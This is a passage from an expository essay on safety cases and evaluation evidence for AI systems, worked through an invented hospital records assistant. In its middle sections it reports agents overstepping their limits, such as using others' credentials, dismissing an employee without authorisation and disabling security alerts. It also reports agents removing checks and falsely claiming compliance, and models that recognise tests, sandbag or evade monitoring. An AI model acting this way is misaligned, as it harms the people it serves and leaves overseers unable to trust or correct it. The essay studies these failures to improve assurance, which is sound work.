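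Stage 3 covers data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers must remove signs that UK roads don't have. Too few images show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They record all this in a log, justify their data requirements in a report, and keep separate data sets for development, the developers' own tests, and verification.

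In stage 4, learning, the developers train many candidate models and choose one. They log each decision and the reason for it, and a reviewer can read this log alongside the internal test results.

Stage 5 is verification, which must be independent of development. The testers use images the developers haven't had access to, and include many difficult ones, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They can also use a tool called DeepCert to find a level of fog below which the model won't misclassify any image in the verification set. The evidence is the test results, any proofs, and a justification of the data.

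In stage 6, deployment, the engineers put the model into the car and have to show, for example through integration tests, that it still meets its safety requirements. A detector that did well on stored images could fail if the car's computer skips frames.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models such as image classifiers, not for large language models. The hospital can follow stages 1, 2, 5 and 6 fairly closely. But it bought its language model from a developer and has never seen most of the training data, so it can supply evidence from stages 3 and 4 only for training it did itself. It should list the rest as an assumption or ask the developer for it.

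The difficult images in stage 5 are good for finding faults, but they don't show how often the detector will fail on an ordinary drive. Estimating that rate requires a sample that resembles ordinary use.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a system fails on a proportion *p* of requests. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, find the value that would make a clean run only 5% likely:

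(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Version 5 of the hospital's assistant handles 3,000 test requests without a mistake, so, with 95% confidence, its failure rate is at most about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%. One mistake would have raised this limit to about 0.16%. To support a limit of one failure per 100,000 requests by testing alone, the hospital would need 300,000 test requests without a mistake.

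The 0.1% is an average, so some categories of request could have worse results. The hospital uses its ontology to divide requests by role (doctor, nurse, other clinical staff, non-clinical staff), record type (current notes, test results, prescriptions, psychiatric notes, sealed records) and circumstance (open task, no open task, confirmed emergency). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 categories. Some should never occur, such as a porter with an open care task, but a data error could produce one.

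If the testers spread their 3,000 requests evenly, each category gets 50, and the limit in each is 3 / 50, or about 6%. This is consistent with the 0.1% limit for the whole test, because each category makes up one sixtieth of the requests, and 6% of one sixtieth is 0.1%. The assistant could wrongly show psychiatric notes to one in every 17 nurses who have no open task, make no other mistakes, and still have about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

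If the assistant failed 6% of the time in that category, it and the conventional program together would let through 6 unauthorised requests in 100,000, on the earlier assumptions about the program. That is six times the hospital's limit. To show that the assistant's failure rate is at most 0.1% in every category, the hospital would need 180,000 trials without a failure, so it will probably have to concentrate on the categories where a mistake would do most harm.

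Spreading trials evenly across categories also has a drawback, because some kinds of request are more common than others. If doctors with an open task asking for current notes account for 40% of real requests, the 50 trials in that category can't rule out a 6% failure rate there, which alone would mean failures in 2.4% of all requests. The hospital should draw requests at random from actual use to estimate the overall failure rate, and sample each category separately to support claims about categories.

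The trials also have to be independent. If the testers write 300 scenarios and reword each one ten times, and the assistant responds the same way to all ten wordings, they have in effect run 300 trials, and the limit is 1%.

### When an attacker chooses the requests

The 3/*n* limit applies to requests drawn from the same mix as the test. Someone who wants to read a former partner's record will instead try different wordings until one works, then reuse it. A fault that affects one ordinary request in a million could affect every request he sends after he finds it.

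Persistence helps him even if he has no skill. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 700 attempts give him a 50% chance of getting the record, and 3,000 a 95% chance. The hospital can make this harder by limiting repeated requests and alerting the duty manager, neither of which depends on the language model.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested closed models with single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. Depending on the model, the single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and the conversation attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a buyer who compared only single-message scores might not choose the model that best resists conversation attacks.

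Adversarial tests therefore support the claim that a particular team, with a given amount of access and time, found no way in. Developers are starting to automate this testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditing agents with plenty of computing power that change a model's task and surroundings, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI wants to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases. When an audit reveals a gap, OpenAI writes a fixed test for the new fault, which it can use later to check whether the fault has returned.

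A formal proof is better protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because it covers every possible input. The hospital could prove that its conventional program releases a record only if the data contain an open task or a confirmed emergency. An attacker could not then bypass this rule by rewording a request. The proof wouldn't help if the data were wrong, or if the assistant repeated something from a record it had properly opened for somebody else.

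*LEANGUARD* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. It takes written policies for retail, airline and telecom services and formalises the parts a program can enforce when an agent calls a tool. The rules are in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Software drafted them and people corrected them. Two of the rules are stricter than the policy they came from, so the guard can block actions the policy allows. The researchers count those cases separately.

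A guard that works as designed may still make an agent useless. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), the researchers first check that their guard conforms to its policy, then run a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to see whether agents can still do useful work. Under their specifications, the guard should pass five tool calls unchanged, pass 54 after altering what the agent receives, defer two and deny ten. The hospital could use this kind of alteration to let the surgeon see Mr Okafor's record without the psychiatric notes. The adversary in this evaluation doesn't know the guard's policy or how the guard works, so the results give little evidence of how well it would resist an insider who does.

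### How well agents follow a long policy

Many workplace rules are hard to reduce to a check on a tool call, so companies give the agent the written rules and trust it to comply. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In earlier benchmarks such as τ-bench, where agents serve simulated airline and retail customers, many tasks share a policy of a few pages. *HANDBOOK.md* changed the thresholds and named authorities for every task, so an agent had to read that task's handbook. Programs checked the final files, mailboxes and calendars against 824 criteria, 28% of which concerned things the agent must not do.

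The best of thirty configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of its runs. The best from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 23.5%. These results are from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may do better. Agents often missed only one criterion. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one miss, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to roughly 46%. But the missed criterion was frequently an approval or a limit on what the agent could do, which the handbook was meant to enforce.

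In one task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a different person, a vice-president, emailed an order to dismiss someone immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every run the researchers examined. In one of them, it looked for the written authorisation, found none and dismissed the person anyway. In another task, medical test results had expired one day earlier, and the handbook required the agent to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without ever opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed run ended with a similar claim, which is a further reason not to accept an agent's explanation as evidence of compliance.

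The 36.2% is an average over four runs of each task, so it estimates the chance of succeeding on a single attempt. A company that uses an agent every day also needs to know how reliably it succeeds when it repeats a task. If all the tasks were equally hard for Claude Fable 5 and its runs were independent, it would pass all four runs on only 1.7% of tasks (0.362⁴) and at least one run on 83%. If it always passed some tasks and always failed the others, both figures would be 36.2%. The true figures probably lie in between. GPT-5.5's repeated dismissals suggest that some failures are consistent, which at least makes them easier to find in testing.

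Even with a high success rate, the chance of avoiding any error falls quickly over repeated requests. If the hospital's assistant were right 99% of the time and a nurse made 20 independent requests in a shift, the chance that it would get all 20 right is only about 82%.

An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. The assistant might show a doctor an unsealed record without checking for a seal, which would look like success until a record was sealed. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) therefore passes an agent only if it reaches the correct outcome and follows the required procedure. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, notes that a tool may accept an operation the policy forbids. The hospital's testers should include such operations, because an assistant that assumes it may do anything its tools allow would otherwise pass.

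### Faulty graders and unrepresentative prompts

HANDBOOK.md's programs can check whether an email was sent, but a person or another language model usually has to judge whether a sentence gives away a patient's medical history. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a set of recommendations, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", where an eval is a test of a model's behaviour. According to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, Anthropic notes that AI judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A judge may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow it.

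If the hospital's grader misses one breach in five at random, the limit after 3,000 clean verdicts rises only from 0.1% to 0.125%. A grader that misses every breach of one type is much worse, because no number of trials will reveal those breaches. Adding AI graders may not help. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that AI safety judges share a blind spot, and concludes that audits shouldn't rely on the judges alone. The hospital should have people check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

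The prompts can distort test results as much as the grader can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that a model may answer "How do I make homemade fireworks?" differently from a direct question about explosives, and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* adds that results can change with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

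Tests that use single questions also miss harm that develops over a conversation. In Anthropic's example, as Business Standard describes it, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless alone. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. In the hospital, a locum might ask which ward Mr Okafor is on, then who his surgeon is, and finally about his notes.

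Anthropic also objects to scoring models by how often they refuse, because a model that declined every conversation about suicide would score well but leave people without the support they need. The hospital added its Access claim for the same reason. But Anthropic's tests measure whether the model did the right thing, so they are closer to evidence of adequacy than to evidence of compliance with a particular rule.

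Good test prompts lose their value if developers keep using them. *nostalgebraist's shortform* criticizes the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, which describes running the same tests on many versions during training and using the results to guide it. If a developer continues until the tests pass, the released model is certain to pass them. Suppose the hospital's developers try 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1% and independent faults. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean run on 3,000 requests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. AMLAS avoids this by keeping the verification data away from the developers, but this works only as long as they don't see the results and try again.

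### Models that recognise a test

In Apollo Research's tests, Astra often showed signs of recognising that it was being evaluated, which leaves open how such a model would behave elsewhere. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, for instance one of dangerous abilities, to make its release more likely or to reduce how closely it is monitored.

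In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what they were supposed to do in an evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising because one might expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Models' interpretations of the test's purpose helped to explain the difference. For example, a model might treat a warning as an obstacle it was supposed to get past.

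Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests still tended to behave better in real use. If this holds for the hospital, its test is a reasonable way to choose between versions 4 and 5, but a less reliable way to show that version 5 fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has new models continue them. When the task involves tools, another model simulates their responses, and inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that it is a test. The hospital can do something easier: send the assistant real requests from the wards for a few weeks and compare its answers with the old system's decisions. The old system still decides who sees what during that time, so the assistant's answers affect nobody.

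### Changes after testing

A test result can also stop applying without anyone editing the model. Many language models are divided into sub-networks called "experts" and use only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The company running the model can save computing power by using fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that this can make the model less safe, a risk that had been overlooked. It proposes keeping all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, presumably because the opening words often determine whether a model refuses. A supplier could reduce the number of experts without changing the version number, so the hospital should require notice of such changes in the contract.

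The assistant's behavior also depends on the instructions and filters around the model. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, it used the developer interface and warned that many findings wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and safety filters. The hospital should therefore test the assistant as it runs on the ward terminals. It should also repeat a fixed set of requests regularly to detect unannounced changes.

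Monitoring a system in use provides the most representative evidence, because it covers the requests people actually make. Each month, an auditor could draw 300 decisions at random and check them against the care-task data. A month with no failures limits the failure rate to 1%, and ten such months limit it to 0.1% if neither the system nor the way staff use it has changed. Monitoring can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes an agent that was told not to send Slack messages and disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them.

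OpenAI warns that monitors miss some misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that safeguards which block an action hide what the model would have done next. The hospital's conventional program causes a similar problem because it can block requests that the assistant has approved. If the logs contain only the records that staff saw, the assistant will look safer than it is, so the logs should also include those blocked requests.

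### Keeping the evidence trustworthy

A reviewer has to know which system produced a result. For each test, the hospital should record the model version and instructions, the versions of the policy, ontology and grader, who ran the test, and which safeguards were on. These details also have to be checked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but the models reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured, so any record that described that environment as isolated would have been wrong.

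The system under test shouldn't write the log of its own actions. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the test environment logs every tool call and which part of the system made it, and no component can enter its own name. A separate program then replays the calls in a fresh copy of the environment and judges each one by the facts at the time of the call. For example, the radiologist properly opened Mr Okafor's record on 5 June, but her task had closed by the end of the day, so a checker that used only the final data would wrongly count her access as a breach.

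Digital signatures protect the results afterwards. The tester's software calculates a hash of the results file and signs it with a private key that only the tester holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the test was any good, or that the tester didn't run it ten times and sign only the best result. To make such selective reporting harder, the tester can sign the test plan before starting and number every run, including the failures.

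It also matters who does the testing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Outside evaluation of this kind is an improvement on developers testing their own models, although Anthropic still decides which evaluators to work with.

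The hospital can't arrange that kind of access to its supplier, but it can hire testers who report to the patient-safety board instead of the project manager. The testers should write their requests after the developers finish version 5, and keep those requests secret until they have tested version 6 too.

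## From evidence and doubts to a level of confidence

The invented hospital now has a clean test of 3,000 requests, a proof about its conventional program and a plan for monthly audits. Its patient-safety board must decide whether this is enough to put version 5 of the assistant on the wards. (All the hospital's figures are invented.)

The board can use Assurance 2.0 to judge the case. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, what objections people have raised, and how much risk the remaining doubts carry. They had already argued in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement.

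### Checking the steps and weighing the evidence

A step in the argument is valid if the lower claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a study led by Steve Barrett, gives the example of a company whose AI model might help with cyberattacks. The company claims that it can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It supports this with three lower claims: it will detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within five more days, and shut the model down within one day of learning that the safety claim is false.

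The total is seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. The side-claim is that each does, which makes the step valid. A reviewer can then question that claim, for example by asking whether staff revise safety cases at weekends.

Every claim has to connect to the top claim, and every branch has to end in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that somebody has accepted. Software can check much of this. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true, and people have to judge whether they are.

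The board should ask how much each item of evidence changed its confidence in a claim. If it was 95% confident before a test and 96% confident afterwards, the claim is probable but the test contributed very little. One measure of this change, named after Keynes, is log(P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)), where *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence. Another, named after Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Assurance 2.0 doesn't set a minimum for either, so each organisation has to choose its own.

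A second item of evidence changes confidence by this ratio:

P(*C* | *E*₁ and *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* and *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

A second piece of evidence raises confidence most when it would be expected if the claim were true, but surprising given only the first piece. Suppose the hospital's first test leaves the board 80% confident, and the testers then reword the same requests and run them again. If the assistant would pass 99% of the time were the claim true and 98% of the time overall, a pass raises confidence only to 81%. If the second piece of evidence is instead an audit of real requests, which would come out clean 99% of the time were the claim true but only 85% of the time overall, a clean result raises confidence from 80% to 93%.

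### Searching for defeaters

Once the positive argument is in place, people look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. A defeater can cast doubt on the claim itself, as when an auditor finds that the assistant showed a record to a porter. It can cast doubt on the evidence, as when the grader turns out to have missed some breaches. Or it can cast doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim, as when there is a sign that the test copy recognised that its patients were made up.

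Until somebody resolves a defeater, Assurance 2.0 treats the claim that the defeater challenges, and every claim above it, as unsupported. If the defeater turns out to be wrong, the argument stands again. If it is right, the authors have to change the system or the argument.

The study of frontier AI safety cases offers a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, or would force the authors to restructure it, come before the rest. The others get a score: the probability that the defeater is right, plus the confidence gained if it is wrong, divided by the effort of finding out. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that new attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. Another is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. With made-up inputs, their scores are:

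(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The team would therefore investigate detection first. The gains in confidence are too small beside the other figures to affect the order much, although the study lets teams weight each factor differently.

Some doubts will remain, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sorts them by the risk they carry. A significant doubt poses too much risk on its own, so whoever writes the case must deal with it. A minor doubt is acceptable alone, but many together may not be. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-analysis tool might be tolerable when a hundred would not. A negligible doubt stays harmless however often it occurs. Someone has to record each doubt that remains and justify accepting it. In the hospital, one such doubt is that the duty manager will sometimes miss an emergency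 alert during a busy night.

This is harder when nobody knows what the harm would look like. The company in the seven-day example monitors for new kinds of attack because it can't test for attacks nobody has imagined. If it doubts that its monitoring is fast enough, it has to assess the risk from those same attacks. The study suggests putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the company could recover from an attack it failed to foresee.

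### Indefeasible justification

Assurance 2.0 aims for indefeasible justification, a term from the philosophy of knowledge. A justification is indefeasible if no further information would overturn the conclusion. By this standard, the people writing an assurance case are finished when they can't find a credible doubt that would change the decision. They can still have doubts, as long as they have identified them and are confident that those doubts wouldn't change the decision.

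Nobody can confirm that a case has reached this standard, because that would require knowing everything anyone might later discover. Someone who relied on OpenAI's finding in March 2026 that models could barely control their written reasoning had respectable evidence, but it was out of date by September. The people who write a case can only search hard and report how they searched. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the standard is "very demanding", which is why they want people to examine a case from several perspectives.

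### Adding up the doubts

The board may still want a number. If a set of premises guarantees a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. Let *d*₁ to *dₙ* be the doubts in the premises, meaning the probabilities that each is false. Then:

P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(at least one premise is false) ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*

The sum of the doubts about the premises can overstate the total doubt because it counts a situation twice when two premises are both false. The sum never understates the total doubt, however the premises are related.

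Suppose the hospital has reduced its compliance claim to five premises that together guarantee it.

| Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|
| The hospital's claims cover the whole record rule | 1% |
| The conventional program does what the proof says | 1% |
| The ontology's definition of "treating" matches the policy | 2% |
| The data on care tasks and emergencies are accurate | 3% |
| The assistant on the wards is as reliable as the test indicated | 5% |

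The doubts add up to 12%, so the board can be at least 88% confident in the claim. If the premises are independent, it can multiply the confidences instead:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.885

This gives 88.5%, which is almost the same. (The sum is exact only if no two premises can be false together, not when the doubts are independent, as the study of frontier AI cases claims.) Even if the doubts overlapped completely, the chance that all five premises were true would be only 95%, because the doubt about the assistant alone is 5%.

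The 5% in the last row comes from the 95% confidence limit on the clean test. Treating a statistical limit as a degree of belief is a judgement, and the board could reasonably raise the 5% to allow for the difference between the test and the wards.

The calculation also shows where more work would help. Halving the doubt about the assistant would raise the lower limit to 90.5%, while eliminating both of the 1% doubts would raise it only to 90%.

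Long arguments score poorly on this measure. In the seven-day example, the three lower claims, their evidence and the side-claims make seven items to estimate. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each, and the example is only a small fragment of a full safety case. With the study's made-up estimates, confidence in the three lower claims is 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding up the doubts gives a lower limit of zero for confidence in the conclusion, while multiplying these three figures by the confidence in the last side-claim gives 17%.

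A more careful argument can also get a lower level of confidence. Suppose the hospital replaces its premise about the data with ten specific ones, each with a doubt of 0.5%. The total doubt rises from 12% to 14%, although the board now knows much more about the data. Assurance 2.0 allowed assessors to adjust the result by hand in such cases, but two assessors could get different results from the same argument.

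### How the premises support the claim

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that they "no longer recommend" either adding doubts or multiplying confidences for general use. Both methods ignore why an argument has several lower claims. Two claims might both be necessary, or they might be separate reasons to believe the same thing. The new method has a different calculation for each relation. These are the results for three lower claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

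| Relation between the lower claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their doubts may be related in any way | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| All are needed, and each builds on those before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
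| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Highest value | 90% |
| Each addresses the same concerns in an independent way | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

In the third row, 89% and 95% are the confidences in the later claims given that the earlier ones are true. The result ranges from 55% to 99.7%, so choosing the right relation can matter far more than refining the estimates. The hospital's five premises are all needed, so adding up their doubts remains a valid, cautious choice.

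The weighted average is better understood as the share of concerns that have been dealt with than as the probability that the system is safe from every hazard. Suppose 60% of the concerns are about one hazard, 30% about another and 10% about everything else, and confidence in the corresponding claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, but the chance that all three claims are true can't exceed 80%, the lowest of the three confidence levels.

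The last row of the table can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from automated analysis of the code. If the two methods are independent, the doubt falls to 5% × 10% = 0.5%. They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent and sufficient. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, lower than the confidence from testing alone. That seems wrong, since the tests would still provide some confidence if the side-claim were false.

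A Bayesian network can represent more complicated relations. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain fact to the facts it influences, with a table of probabilities for each. The hospital's assistant and its conventional program both depend on the care-task data. Suppose there is a 97% chance that the data are accurate. With accurate data, the program fails to block a particular kind of improper request with probability 1%, and the assistant agrees to it with probability 2%. With inaccurate data, these probabilities are 60% and 50%. The chance that both fail is:

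(0.97 × 0.01 × 0.02) + (0.03 × 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.0092

Overall, the program fails with probability 2.8% and the assistant with probability 3.4%. Multiplying these as if the failures were independent gives about a 0.1% probability that both fail, but the true figure is over nine times as high. Nearly all the risk comes from inaccurate data, so the hospital should improve the data before it improves the assistant again.

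The drawback is that somebody must estimate every entry. Bloomfield and Rushby built a network for a software-testing argument and admit that they plucked its probabilities "from the air". They still found it useful because changing the values showed that the weak point was how the testers decided whether a result was correct. They recommend such networks only for steps with complicated dependencies, and note that nobody can generate one automatically from the argument.

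Eliminative argumentation avoids probabilities by counting resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the notation *x*|*y*, in which *x* is the number of defeaters resolved and *y* is the total number in the argument. If the hospital's reviewers find ten reasons for doubt and the authors resolve seven, the result is 7|10. This doesn't mean 70% confidence, because the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolution adds.

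The board therefore needs to see the defeaters as well as the count. A superficial review that finds two trivial doubts and resolves both gets 2|2, which looks better than 28|30 from a thorough one. The thorough review is much more reassuring if its two unresolved doubts are about the font on the refusal message, but not if they are about whether anyone can open sealed records. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, relates confidence to the severity of defeaters as well as their number.

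It is also unclear whether resolving a defeater should make anyone more confident than they were before they thought of it. Suppose a reviewer wonders whether the assistant ignores seals, and a test shows that it doesn't. The result may only restore the board's earlier confidence. But if the board had never considered seals, it has learned something about the assistant, so a modest increase in confidence seems reasonable.

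### Objections to putting a number on confidence

In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or other ways of combining evidence, and one took a weighted average of several attributes. Dempster-Shafer theory lets people record ignorance separately from disbelief.

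Graydon and Holloway found that the people proposing these methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them through controlled experiments or historical studies. Some methods could give implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

Researchers interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases, and 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods. Some doubted that a single number could reliably summarise qualitative evidence. Only one was positive, having used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates. A sample of 19 is too small to establish what the profession thinks, but it suggests that many of the intended users of these methods remain unconvinced.

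Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they check whether an argument is sound before calculating anything, so they don't rely on the number to expose bad logic. They also attached little significance to the absolute values from their earlier method and used them for comparison, for example to find the weakest part of a case. The criticism weakens that use only a little. The hospital can learn that the assistant is its largest source of doubt whether the true doubt is 4% or 8%.

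They also argue that their 2025 method avoids the implausible results Graydon and Holloway found in other methods. This is useful, but a method can handle every known counterexample and still give numbers that don't match how often systems fail. Showing that they match would take the kind of experiment or historical study that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

Refusing to use numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a major strategic failure in which people had interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. Their opposing example is the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious concerns about how the seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated how much was unknown. A board that receives "88%" should therefore also receive the five premises.

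A numerical confidence level can also make testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have justified 95% confidence that a system contains no critical faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure justify expecting about 10*n* more hours without a critical failure. Without that prior confidence, the same testing justifies expecting only about *n* more. An aircraft manufacturer can start with assurance for the first few months and the first few aircraft, then extend it as experience accumulates. This works only if the assurance case justifies the 95% confidence.

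If the board wants a claim about a failure rate, the claim should state the rate and the argument should support it. For example, the claim could be "At most one wrongful disclosure per 100,000 unauthorised requests". The 88% is the board's confidence in that claim, so it doesn't mean that 12% of disclosures will be wrongful.

### Estimating confidence for frontier AI

Most premises in the hospital's assurance case can be tested or audited. Safety cases for the most advanced AI models often depend on predictions about people, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline. The frontier AI study tried to make such estimates more repeatable with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give their forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own.

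The experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with roles such as economist or policy analyst. They had up to five rounds to reach a consensus. They answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled after the model's training data ended. Their probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

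The researchers then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters in a published template for a cyber-misuse safety case was right. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning. When they repeated the process ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points.

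This shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate, because fifty copies of one model probably share most of their mistakes, whatever roles they play. The researchers also found that the panel's largest disagreements with Metaculus often involved fast-changing political or organisational events, and a safety case needs answers to similar questions. They suggest combining the models with human experts.

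They think estimating the probabilities can improve a case even if the final number isn't credible, because it makes people ask which doubts matter. They recommend showing executives, alongside any number, how good the evidence and argument are and how far outsiders agree. They also recommend describing the risk in negative terms, since positive wording can encourage people to take more risk. The hospital's board should hear that there may be up to a 12% chance that the compliance claim is false, as well as that the board can be 88% confident in it.

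### When authors look only for support

All these methods start from premises and doubts that somebody has written down, and the people who write a case have a reason to choose convenient ones. Rushby identifies confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as the main human weakness that an evaluation has to counter. Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, made this a central criticism of safety cases in 2011. She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, and that engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe.

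The best-known example is the British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

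This supports Leveson's warning about motivation, but it also suggests that a properly prepared case would have been worth having. The question is how to get people to prepare one properly when they expect to find that the system is safe.

AI developers have the same problem. A company that wants to show its model can't help with cyberattacks might choose test tasks the model is likely to fail, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The frontier AI study compares the people who write a safety case to defence lawyers, who argue as strongly as they can for one side. It proposes appointing others to argue the opposite side, so that their biases offset each other. The writers first criticise their own case, then colleagues who didn't work on it do, and finally outsiders do.

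The comparison with a court is limited because a prosecutor can obtain evidence and appeal to a judge, whereas an outside reviewer may see only what the company provides. The reviewer may also have only three weeks to examine a case that fifty people at the company are working on. The two sides' biases won't cancel out if one side has most of the information and time.

Assurance 2.0 includes an active search for defeaters, or objections, using counterclaims and counter-cases. Murugesan and colleagues say that this reduces confirmation bias. A counter-case is a full argument for the opposite conclusion. The hospital could ask its testers to argue that the assistant will show records to people who shouldn't see them. They might start with agency nurses who change wards often, trace how late the data are, and find a few hours each week in which former carers still have access. A reviewer who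 reads only the original case is less likely to look for such gaps.

Recording each defeater and its answer also makes it harder to forget an awkward question, but it doesn't improve the answer. Somebody can mark the most serious doubt in the case as resolved and cite only training slides. The outside reviewers should therefore read the answers as well as check that they exist.

The study gives one example of outside review working. Reviewers of a missile defence system found that it was vulnerable to an accidental launch. Someone involved said they found the problem partly because they weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. The study also cites a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases without thorough external evaluation could become a "box-checking exercise".

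This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because it is one participant's account of a success. It can't show how often outside reviewers miss something or whether a different internal team would have found the fault. The two reviewers who looked for fallacies in published safety cases often marked different passages, which is a reason to use more than one reviewer. The hospital could test its own reviewers by planting a few known errors in a copy of the case and counting how many they find.

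### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A good safety case used to be fairly good evidence that its authors understood the system, because they couldn't have written it otherwise. A language model can now write a coherent case that nobody understands, and a busy executive can approve it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that decision-makers be required to demonstrate their understanding.

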